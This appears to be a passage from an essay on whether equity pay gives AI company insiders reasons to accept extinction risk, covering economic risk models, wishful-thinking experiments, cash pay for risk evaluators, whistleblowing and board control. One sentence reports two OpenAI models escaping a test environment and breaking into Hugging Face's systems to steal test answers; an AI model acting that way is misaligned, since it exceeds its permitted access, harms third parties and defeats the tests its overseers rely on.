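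Jones also considered a single gamble that society must take or refuse. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is again one minus the ratio of utility before to utility after. Growth of 10% would justify a 35% chance of extinction if utility is nearly logarithmic, but only 4.9% if it takes the more curved form. Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% limit only to 7.1%, because utility in that form has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already close to it.

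An insider's choice differs from society's because a successful gamble could multiply her wealth overnight, whereas 10% growth takes more than seven years to double anyone's income. But she is usually richer to begin with, and Jones points out that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to risk their lives for higher living standards, at least if the value of an extra dollar falls with wealth as quickly as he thinks likely.

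*The Economics of p(doom)* compares an economy that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI raises growth to 30%, unless it kills everyone at the start. If society discounts the future at 3% a year, it should accept an extinction risk of up to 45% under logarithmic utility. For a moderately curved utility function, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. For one with the same curvature as 1 − $10,000 ÷ wealth, it is about 0.001%.

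That last figure is thousands of times smaller than Jones's 4.9%, although the curvature is the same. Most of the difference comes from the break-even level, the consumption at which life is no better than death. Jones chose this level to match the $10 million value of a life. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* are consistent with people now consuming about 47,000 times the break-even level. On that assumption, someone who lives on $47,000 a year would rather live on $2 a year than die. Raising the break-even level to $1,000 a year would increase the acceptable risk from 0.001% to about 1.2%. The tiny figures are therefore weak evidence that a selfish person would refuse almost any gamble.

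The people who decide may also differ from the average person. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the heads of AI companies have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, though this is an impression drawn from their public appearances and careers, not a measurement. If it is right, extra money may lose its value to these executives even more slowly than logarithmic utility implies, and they could want a second fortune nearly as much as the first.

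### What a precaution is worth, and to whom

The same value of life can be used to estimate how much to spend on precautions. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values her life at $10 million, which is more than the average annual income in the United States of about $85,000 a person. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) built a model around this comparison. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's national income during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

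His main case assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of ten years. It also assumes that unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Even though people in this case care only about their own lives, they should spend 15.8% of national income on reducing the risk in each of the ten years.

All of these inputs are guesses, so Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, usually because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, society should spend nothing. The case for spending is strong if the risk is near 1% and research can reduce it, but the model cannot show that either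 is true.

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives an even higher figure. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discounting as before, society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The figure is so large partly because people in that scenario expect to become extremely rich, so even the remaining eighth of their consumption would soon exceed what anyone has now.

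Both calculations treat society as a single person who pays for safety and receives all of its benefits, but an insider receives almost none of them. Suppose she could remove a 1% risk of extinction by delaying a release, and the delay would cost her $1 million in lost share value. The delay would be worth $100,000 to each of 340 million Americans, or about $34 trillion in total. If she values her own life like an average American, she gets only $100,000 of that and has no selfish reason to delay.

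A richer insider, with $45 million, might decide differently. Under logarithmic utility, she would pay about $3.6 million to remove the same risk, so the delay would be worth its cost even if she considered only her own interests. Precautions are more attractive to insiders who have more wealth that is already safe and less that depends on the release.

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Chevalier (2025) questioned whether the usual value of life applies to extinction. That value comes from decisions about things like car safety, where the people who pay mostly protect themselves, whereas if one country makes AI safer, every other country benefits without paying. To apply the value to extinction, Jones also has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

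She tested this on asteroids, which could also destroy a city or a civilisation. She estimated that the United States had spent at most about $3 billion on asteroid defence since 2015, and guessed that this had lowered the ten-year chance of a strike that would wipe out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's model. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so opposition to the idea cannot explain the low spending.

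Chevalier's possible explanations are that people really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, that they struggle to understand very small probabilities, or that governments hope others will pay. Her rough calculation cannot distinguish between these, but it does suggest that governments will not automatically compensate when AI companies take too little care. It is weaker evidence about insiders' fear for their own lives, because extinction would kill them just as a fatal car crash would.

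### What competition adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could lead teams to neglect safety even if a disaster would ruin all of them. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and k and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

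A team gets a utility of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by k, and each win that it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins have now become more dangerous. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

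s × e ÷ k = 1 ÷ n, so s = k ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With k = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams still have a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The risk can also rise when each team learns its own capability. With two teams at maximum enmity, it rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners.

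An insider's equity can be used to estimate her enmity, e. If her utility is u(A) when a rival wins and u(B) when her own company wins, e is 1 − u(A) ÷ u(B), which is also the largest risk of disaster she would accept for the money. If she has $1 million when she loses and $45 million when she wins, e is 0.45 under logarithmic utility, and five teams of such people would cause a disaster 56% of the time. Under the more curved utility function, e is only about 0.01, and the teams would take every precaution.

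An insider who has sold all her shares has no financial reason to mind losing, so her e is zero unless she has other reasons to mind, as she often might. For example, a founder who believes that a rival would build AI carelessly, or hand it to a dictator, could have a very high e without owning any shares.

More recent models also account for how long a race takes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them makes shares in all three worthless, as the argument about selling assumes. The companies race anyway, because a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize if there is no catastrophe.

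In the main scenario, the race to superhuman AI takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the companies would take 55 months and the risk would fall to 12%. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The risk is higher without the common rule because each company counts the danger to its own value but not to the value of the other two.

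These figures show only what a prize could do. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the pull of the prize so that companies would race at that speed. The share of the danger that he attributes to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the companies already count all the harm that their own speed causes.

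The companies in his model also value each extra dollar equally, whereas an employee who already has $45 million would value further dollars less. That assumption may suit a company whose shareholders own many other investments, but it probably overstates how hard rich employees would push for speed for their own gain. A weaker incentive would greatly reduce the risk in the model, from 75% to 49% if arriving early helped a company's chances half as much.

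Safety work lowers the risk in Gan's model, but the companies use part of the benefit to go faster. When he made each company spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they raised their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still fell, to about 54%. For the same reason, he expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to do little to slow companies down. The accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

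Races need not always end this way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, whereas Gan's companies choose once. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and if either firm moves ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can pause until safety knowledge catches up, each knowing that the other may start racing again if it doesn't pause.

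Suppose racing together would raise profits by 20% a year, while keeping pace with safety would raise them by 10%. Racing is then better for both firms unless it adds more than 10 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. That is an alarming amount of risk for a selfish firm to accept, but the firm in the model loses only its profits, whereas in a real disaster its staff would lose their lives. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took any of the wider harm into account.

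When the risk is low, both firms always race. At intermediate levels they may either race or restrain themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do, and at high levels there is no equilibrium in which both always race. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. The outcome therefore depends on more than the size of the prize. Insiders who agree that the danger is high and can see what their rivals are doing have a selfish reason to slow down, even if they all hold valuable shares.

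In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum private risk from it was 90%, and they chose it more when they were behind. This is some evidence that fear of losing drives people to take risks, but participants could lose only the game and its rewards, so the result may not hold when the risk is death.

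### The exception for longer life

For someone who already has plenty of money, more of it is a weak reason to gamble, and a longer life is a much stronger one. In Jones's single gamble with the more curved form of utility, if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises from 4.9% to 29%, a far bigger increase than infinite wealth brings.

This is because the gain from a longer life and the loss from a risk of death are both measured in years of life. A person with $45 million would get little enjoyment from another $45 million, but she could enjoy another hundred years roughly as much as the first. If utility curves even more sharply, the limit without longer life falls to 1.9%, but the limit with it is still 26.5%.

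The philosopher Bostrom (2026) took this further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people alive now and assumes they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, it might cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

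The 97% figure is a poor guide to how much risk an actual person would accept. It is based on giving the thousandth year of life the same weight as the next one. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the figure falls to about 44%. The 97% figure is also based on comparing an immediate launch with never building superintelligence, while most safety decisions concern a delay of months or years.

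Bostrom also considers delaying the launch. He finds that launching at once is best if the danger is low, but waiting is often worthwhile if research is making the technology safer. The best wait is usually no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime. He favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly, since researchers can learn most once they have the real system to test.

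His simple model probably overstates the harm of delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years but puts too many deaths in the early years. By his own figure, about 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year. If the danger from AI were 20%, a year's delay would benefit someone with a 2.5% yearly risk of death only if it cut the danger below about 18%. A healthy 35-year-old with a yearly risk of 0.2% would benefit if it fell below 19.8%.

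Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable now. AI company staff who are young, healthy and rich therefore have less reason to hurry than most people. An ageing founder might be more eager to launch early, especially because money cannot yet buy what the technology might provide.

Someone who counts future generations may reject the bargain, since extinction would also prevent those generations from existing. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk. Self-interest does not always lead to Bostrom's conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, written when he was 58, the mathematician Haggstrom called the case for speeding up AI abhorrent and worried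 that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

The hope of a longer life does not depend on owning shares. If the treatments reached everyone, an employee who had sold her whole stake would have as much to gain from them as one who had kept it, and she would benefit as much from a rival's success as from her own company's. Selling shares can remove the financial reward for haste, but an employee who is rushing in the hope of living longer would still have that reason to rush.

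## How equity can affect judgement, speech and control

In the earlier calculations, the insider knows how likely a gamble is to kill everyone, compares that risk with the largest one she would accept for the money, and acts. Real insiders must estimate the danger from ambiguous test results, persuade colleagues who disagree, and often leave the decision to someone else. Shares could influence an employee's estimate, her willingness to speak up, and the balance of power inside her company. Many critics of equity pay worry more about these influences than about a deliberate gamble with everyone's lives.

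Motivated reasoning means coming to sincerely believe what suits one's interests. Suppose a company holds back any model with more than a 15% chance of causing a disaster, and an impartial evaluator would put the chance for its newest model at 20%, or odds of one to four. An evaluator who owns shares might unconsciously halve those odds to one to eight, which is an 11% chance, and approve the release. Her fear of death would not stop her, because she would believe that the model met the company's standard.

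Extinction would make shares and cash equally worthless, but this gives an insider a reason to prevent a deadly risk only if she recognises it, and her equity can affect whether she does.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that AI companies pay cash instead of equity to the employees who judge whether a new model is safe to build or release. Most of these risk evaluators receive much of their pay in shares, whose value would probably fall if their employer stopped releasing models. An evaluator who warns that a model is unsafe may therefore lose a great deal of money.

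Replacing equity with cash would be affordable. One participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the leading companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing $600,000 of equity per person would cost $600 million a year for 1,000 employees, but only $30 million for 50 evaluators. The company would also keep the shares it no longer gave them.

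Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who supports cash pay, set out the strongest objection to it that he knew. A warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money. If an evaluator with $5 million of shares wants to stop a release, her colleagues know she isn't saying so lightly. They may also trust her more if she has the same contract as everyone else, because different pay could mark her as an outsider.

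To illustrate the trade-off, suppose one model in ten is dangerous and owning shares makes an evaluator reluctant to raise any alarm, true or false.

| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she warns about a dangerous model | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that she warns about a safe model | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if she warns | 33% | 74% |

The evaluator with shares is right far more often when she warns, but she gives no warning about half of the dangerous models. Managers who stop a release only when danger is more likely than not would ignore warnings from the evaluator paid in cash, so they would stop more dangerous models with the evaluator who owns shares. Managers who stop a release at a one-in-four risk would act on warnings from either, so they would stop 90% of the dangerous models with the evaluator paid in cash and 50% with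 the one who owns shares.

The better arrangement therefore depends on whether evaluators fail to raise alarms or managers fail to heed them, as Greenblatt recognised. Scholl replied that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of estimated risk, so that nobody has to judge a warning by what it cost the person who gave it. Greenblatt agreed that this would be ideal but doubted that real companies would do it. He thought normal equity would be a good choice if all evaluators were incorruptible, but he still recommended cash for existing companies.

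Even if evaluators are paid in cash, their managers still hold shares. An evaluator with no stake may correctly report a 20% risk to an executive who has strong financial reasons to doubt it. Some people therefore wanted to extend cash pay to all technical and policy staff, which would cost far more.

Another suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and enormously good for the world. Ordinary shares already pay nothing after extinction, so windfall equity would change incentives mainly for disasters that leave the company profitable. Someone would also have to decide when the conditions for payment had been met.

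### How insiders describe their own conflicts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the character of its Claude models. When Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking equity in the company, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that the shares might bias his assessments, and that even an unbiased shareholder might prefer something that was worse for the world. He decided to accept the shares for now, but to try to live so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see them lose value, and to reconsider if his role or the wider situation changed.

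Carlsmith wanted the money partly to give away, and partly to help his family and for his own security and freedom. He pointed out that refusing it would not make him impartial, because an employee with only a salary may keep quiet to protect it. He also worried that if safety staff were expected to give up equity and got nothing in return, researchers who care about both safety and money might take jobs making models more capable.

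Carlsmith's plan has a weakness, because he would have to use his own judgement to notice if the shares had begun to distort it. A commitment to sell or give up the shares on a fixed date, or once his role carried a certain amount of influence, would depend less on his judgement.

Another Anthropic employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half his equity to charity, replied that his equity explained only a tiny part of his bias. He thought his friends, colleagues and wish to keep a prestigious job affected him far more. He could not remember thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. He added that if he cared so much about their value, he would put more effort into reducing his tax bill.

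A critic answered that people are often unaware of what influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt him. His best argument, which doesn't depend on introspection, is that his colleagues have promised far more money than he has to the kinds of causes he supports. He therefore estimated that he would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially even if he owned no shares.

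If that is right, his own holding does little harm, but the wider problem is worse than Scholl's proposal assumes. An employee who sold all her shares and gave the money away would still want the share price to rise, because charities she cares about would be waiting for her colleagues' donations. An outsider could learn little about her interest in the company from the date of her sale or the size of her stake.

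### Experiments on stakes and forecasts

People judge their own bias poorly, so a better test is to give them a financial stake at random and see whether their beliefs change. Mayraz did this with 145 Oxford students in *Wishful Thinking* (2011). He showed each student twelve charts of what he described as wheat prices and asked them to predict the price at a later date, which could be anywhere from £4,000 to £16,000. In half of the sessions, he told the students they were farmers, who earned more if the price was high. In the other half, he told them they were bakers, who earned more if it was low. All the students could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

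The students could not influence the price, so wanting a high price gave them no good reason to expect one. Yet the farmers' forecasts were £452 higher on average than the bakers', a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The gap was £390 when it included thirteen students who admitted they had skewed their answers.

Larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce the gap, which was £298 when the maximum bonus was £1 and £645 when it was £5, though the increase may be due to chance. The gap was £635 on charts that students found hard to read and £269 on easier ones. Confident students also seemed more biased than hesitant ones, although the evidence for that is weaker.

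Mayraz explains the results with a model in which people give extra weight to whatever would benefit them. If someone's forecast follows a bell curve, the model gives

shift in forecast = optimism × stake × uncertainty²

Here optimism is a fixed trait of the person, the stake is how much she gains when the price rises by a pound, and uncertainty is the width of the curve (its standard deviation). Doubling the stake doubles the shift, doubling the uncertainty quadruples it, and selling the whole stake removes the shift. In this model, then, a holder's beliefs depend on both the size of her stake and when she sells it.

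There is little evidence on how the size of a stake changes its effect. In two sessions Mayraz halved the stakes, and the gap was £260, compared with £495 in the other sessions. That fits the formula, but only 24 students from those two sessions remained in the analysis, too few to rule out that halving the stake had no effect. The formula also cannot hold for very large stakes. If a stake worth a few pounds moves forecasts by a few hundred pounds, the formula implies that a stake a thousand times as large would move them far outside the range of possible prices.

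A gap of £452 is about 4% of that range, and the roles Mayraz assigned to students explained only about 2% of the variation in their forecasts of the same chart. This gives some support to the Anthropic employee who thought that other influences mattered more. But a small shift can change a decision when the estimate is near the threshold. And if every evaluator in a company owns shares, their errors will tend to be in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

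Later work has not always found the effect. Lahav and Santo (2022), in *Wishful betting*, gave people an interest in high or low wheat prices. They found that people bet more on the prices they wanted, but did not find that people thought those prices more likely. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* suggests how such bets could still mislead a group. In two laboratory market experiments, traders saw others bet heavily on a good outcome, took this as a sign of private information, and became too optimistic themselves. An engineer could make the same mistake if she sees senior colleagues keep their shares and hurry towards a release, and concludes that they know the model is safe when they only hope so.

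### Dread without a stake

Farmers and bakers hoped for money, but people who work on dangerous AI also have something to fear. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people are slower to recognise bad news when it frightens them. In four experiments, 1,116 participants had to say which of two patterns had appeared on a screen.

In the version with electric shocks, participants saw a striped patch, tilted left or right, for about a seventh of a second. One of the two directions meant a one-in-three chance of a mild but painful shock within the next eight seconds. Participants' answers about the tilt did not affect the shock, and they could win money by being right, so they had every reason to report what they saw. The other versions replaced the shock with a loss of money, and two of them also changed the task.

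| Participants | Task | Feared outcome | Accuracy lost when the pattern was threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4 percentage points |
| 221 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of money | 17 points |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Loss of money | 4 points |
| 409 | Majority colour of 100 dots | Loss of money | 8 points |

Across all four experiments, participants were right 78.0% of the time about harmless patterns and 69.7% of the time about threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance. As in Mayraz's experiment, the bias was larger when the evidence was harder to read.

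The experiment with shocks suggests that dread can bias people who have no financial reason to be wrong, so selling shares would not remove this bias. An evaluator paid entirely in cash, or a government inspector who has never owned a share, may still be slow to see that a model could kill her.

In Mayraz's model, the worse an outcome would be for a person, the more biased she is against believing it will happen. The insider with a $44 million stake loses 3.81 units of utility if her company fails and 8.41 if everyone dies. If her optimism halves the odds she gives to the company failing, it would divide the odds she gives to extinction by more than four. The figure depends on the arbitrary value the example gave to death, but the fear of dying could easily bias her more than the shares do.

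One result counts against this extrapolation. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, participants said they felt more anxious, but their bias did not increase by a statistically significant amount. Perhaps the presence of a threat matters more than its size. If the same is true of shares, cutting a $40 million stake to $4 million might do little to improve an evaluator's judgement, and only a stake of zero would help. However, Mayraz mentions an earlier study of self-deception that found a larger bias at higher stakes, so the question is open.

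Some people in these experiments were instead quicker to see threats than safety. Such people may be common among those who choose to work on AI risk. The tasks were also very unlike evaluating a model, which takes a team weeks and leaves time for argument.

Accuracy bonuses up to 200 times larger made participants concentrate harder but did not reduce their bias overall. The exception was the task with coloured dots, where people could check their impression by counting. About 40% of participants counted more often when the bonus was high, and they became more accurate and less biased. Tests that give clear answers may therefore improve an evaluator's judgement more than any change to her pay, because they leave less room for either hope or dread to influence her, while cash pay would remove only the part of the bias that comes from shares.

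### Speaking out while owning shares

Even an employee who recognises a danger may stay quiet about it to protect her equity. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had thought was theirs. OpenAI could also exclude them from tender offers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, and it released former staff from the promise.

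The agreements gave OpenAI a direct way to use equity to discourage criticism, but nobody knows how much criticism they prevented. Some people who signed presumably had nothing critical to say. Others may have kept quiet because they wanted to work in the industry again, or because they owed the company confidentiality anyway. The date of sale also mattered, though in the opposite way to the usual worry about cashing out. Former employees who still held shares had to consider whether each public remark would put their savings at risk, whereas those who had sold all their shares could speak without that worry.

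On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* reports that he had worked there for four months and that staff must stay for six before any shares vest, so he gave up his equity by leaving. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

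If Anthropic had promised him $4 million of shares over four years, with an eighth vesting after six months, another two months of work would have earned him $500,000. His resignation is therefore the kind of costly signal that Greenblatt described. The first post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

The sacrifice may have been easier for Coxon than for most of his colleagues. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so this was not his only chance of wealth. He had also spent too little time at Anthropic to plan his life around the money. His case cannot show how many people with similar fears stayed for their shares, because nobody hears from them.

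Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He objected to the AI race itself and feared that pressure to keep up would lead the company to cut corners later. Because he had no particular danger to report, his case is a poor test of whether equity stops people from reporting one.

Two of his colleagues publicly agreed with him but did not resign. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

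If Marks is right, his remark is some evidence against the theory that owning shares makes people more optimistic, because senior staff usually own more shares. But their worry could have other explanations. Anthropic's early employees joined partly because they already feared AI, and senior staff see evidence that others don't. Senior staff might also be even more worried if they owned no shares.

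An executive who accepts that AI is extremely dangerous may conclude that her own company must therefore build it first, before someone less careful does. Shares could also bias her towards this conclusion, since she stands to gain if the company keeps building. Paddo reports that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. Amodei may be right that his rivals would be less careful, and Marks named the same fear alongside commercial pressure. But an outsider cannot tell how much of the argument's appeal comes from its merits and how much from $20 billion of shares.

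Hubinger and Marks spoke weeks before Anthropic's expected stock market listing, when frightening investors could have cost them and their colleagues a lot of money. That financial risk was probably small, because a warning about extinction gives investors little reason to pay less for a share. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or deliberate marketing.

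That reaction shows a limit to Greenblatt's objection. A colleague knows what the speaker could lose by giving a warning, but a stranger may suspect that the warning helps sell the product. A speaker with no shares may therefore be more persuasive to the public than one with shares to lose. A public warning about a specific fault in a model about to go on sale would be a harder test of the two researchers' independence, because Anthropic could lose customers and the speaker could lose her job.

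### The letter of July 2026

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,171 signatures on its second day and 1,324 soon afterwards, according to the programmer and blogger Willison. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

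Most of these people presumably own equity in the companies that such tools would slow down, so the letter suggests that shares do not silence everyone who holds them. But signing it required little of them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the letter did not call on any company to slow down at the time, and quotes a policy researcher who had spoken to many of the signers and found that they did not want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements of support, according to the consultancy SmarterX, so signers who worked there were agreeing with their employers.

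A slowdown that applied to every company would also cost shareholders much less than one that applied only to their own, because rivals could not take their customers. It might even protect the companies already in front. The letter is therefore what one would expect from people who are afraid, whether or not they are willing to lose money alone.

Shortly before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. This may explain the timing, as such events can influence people regardless of what they own.

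Most staff did not sign. Anthropic alone had about four times as many employees as the letter had signatures from all the companies. Some of the others may have feared for their shares, but they may equally have disagreed with the letter, distrusted the government or never got round to signing.

### Who decides

Even an unbiased and outspoken employee has little effect if decision-makers can ignore her or others can overrule them. OpenAI's structure in 2023 was meant to prevent this. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its independent directors owned no shares. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

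When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors were preparing to buy shares from staff in a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. He returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The share sale later went ahead.

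OpenAI's staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman's firing reversed, but they also had other reasons. The board had explained itself badly, many employees liked Altman, and Microsoft had offered them jobs where they could keep working together. Once most employees had signed the letter, the rest were under pressure to join them. OpenAI had also grown so quickly that many signers had probably not worked there long enough to have much equity to sell.

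A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the dispute was not simply between safety and profit. The episode does show that staff can overturn a decision by directors who have full legal control, and that a company may be especially hard to restrain just before its employees expect to be paid. It does not show that staff would defend their shares against a board that had found a deadly fault in a model.

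In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss argues that legal control is often weaker than it looks. A start-up depends on people who can withhold money, computing power or knowledge, and these people can pressure the directors who have the final vote. Even directors who want only what is best for the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Outside directors also tend to know less about the technology than the people they are supposed to restrain.

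OpenAI had also tried to limit the size of stakes by capping what investors and employees could earn. Weiss doubts that caps work well. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to new models, and a cap on profits does not limit that benefit. Owners near their cap may also become more short-sighted, because they gain little from spending now, on safety or anything else, to make the company worth more later.

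Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the company's restructuring in October 2025 gave him none. His years in charge show that a leader can press ahead with AI development without a direct stake.

Anthropic's directors could one day face the same pressure as OpenAI's. The trust that elects most of them has no financial stake in the company, but employees have a very large one. If the board halted releases over a danger it could not fully explain in public, the share price could collapse within minutes, and employees could threaten to leave for a rival.

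Selling early would weaken that threat. Staff who had already sold most of their shares would lose less money if the board stopped a release, and might more easily believe that the board had a good reason. But they would still have their jobs, friendships and faith in the company to defend, and those may have mattered as much as the money in November 2023.

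## Catastrophes in which some people keep their wealth

The argument that selling shares changes nothing assumes that the catastrophe wipes out everyone's wealth. Extinction would do that, but people who study existential risk usually also include catastrophes that permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, even if nobody dies. A permanent dictatorship would qualify, and so might people slowly losing control of their affairs to machines. Some people could stay rich in either case, and an insider who expects to be one of them has less to fear from such a catastrophe.

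### When stock markets closed in Russia and China

Twentieth-century revolutions in Russia and China each ruined most of the country's investors. The St Petersburg exchange closed in August 1914, reopened briefly in 1917 and then stayed closed for 75 years, according to Investment Office. Communist forces took Shanghai in 1949 and closed its exchange, which reopened in 1990.

Economists disagree about how much shareholders lost in revolutions. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 countries to see whether American returns were typical. Price records stop when a market shuts down, so they had to assume a final loss. They assumed 50% in an earlier version, according to NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), and 75% in the published paper. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the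 Apocalypse*, argue that the loss should be 100% because revolutionaries abolished shareholders' property rights entirely.

Prices from before the closures are better evidence because they were recorded. Markets that closed permanently fell by 27% in their final year, compared with 16% for markets that closed and recovered. An investor who began that year with $100 of shares in a market that closed permanently therefore had about $73 just before the closure. If she kept the shares, she had $18 left under Jorion and Goetzmann's published assumption and nothing under Białkowski and Ronn's. If she sold in time, she avoided most of the loss, provided she could put the money somewhere safe.

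Shanghai's investors could preserve much of their wealth by moving it to Hong Kong. Taylor's *The Fall of the Shanghai Stock Exchange* follows four Shanghai companies whose shares also traded in Hong Kong. By his figures, $10,000 held in these shares in July 1947 was worth about $2,400 by December 1953. An investor who had switched to ordinary Hong Kong shares at the start would have had $10,500, and one who had waited until April 1949, when Shanghai was falling, would still have had about $8,600.

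Selling shares for local cash was far worse than keeping them. In August 1948 a US dollar bought about four gold yuan, the new Chinese currency, and by September 1949 it bought 425 million. Someone who sold $10,000 of shares for gold yuan and kept the notes would have ended up with less than a hundredth of a cent. German bondholders suffered a similar loss in the hyperinflation of 1922 and 1923, according to Investment Officer. In Russia, investors lost both their bonds and their shares.

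An early sale therefore helped only if the seller moved the proceeds somewhere the disaster didn't reach, such as Hong Kong. AI might cause a disaster that leaves no such place.

### A seizure of power

A small group might use AI to take over a country or even the world. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) points out that fewer people would have to cooperate for an army of machines to act. He is unsure whether coups would become easier, because commanders could also write limits on the army's use into code.

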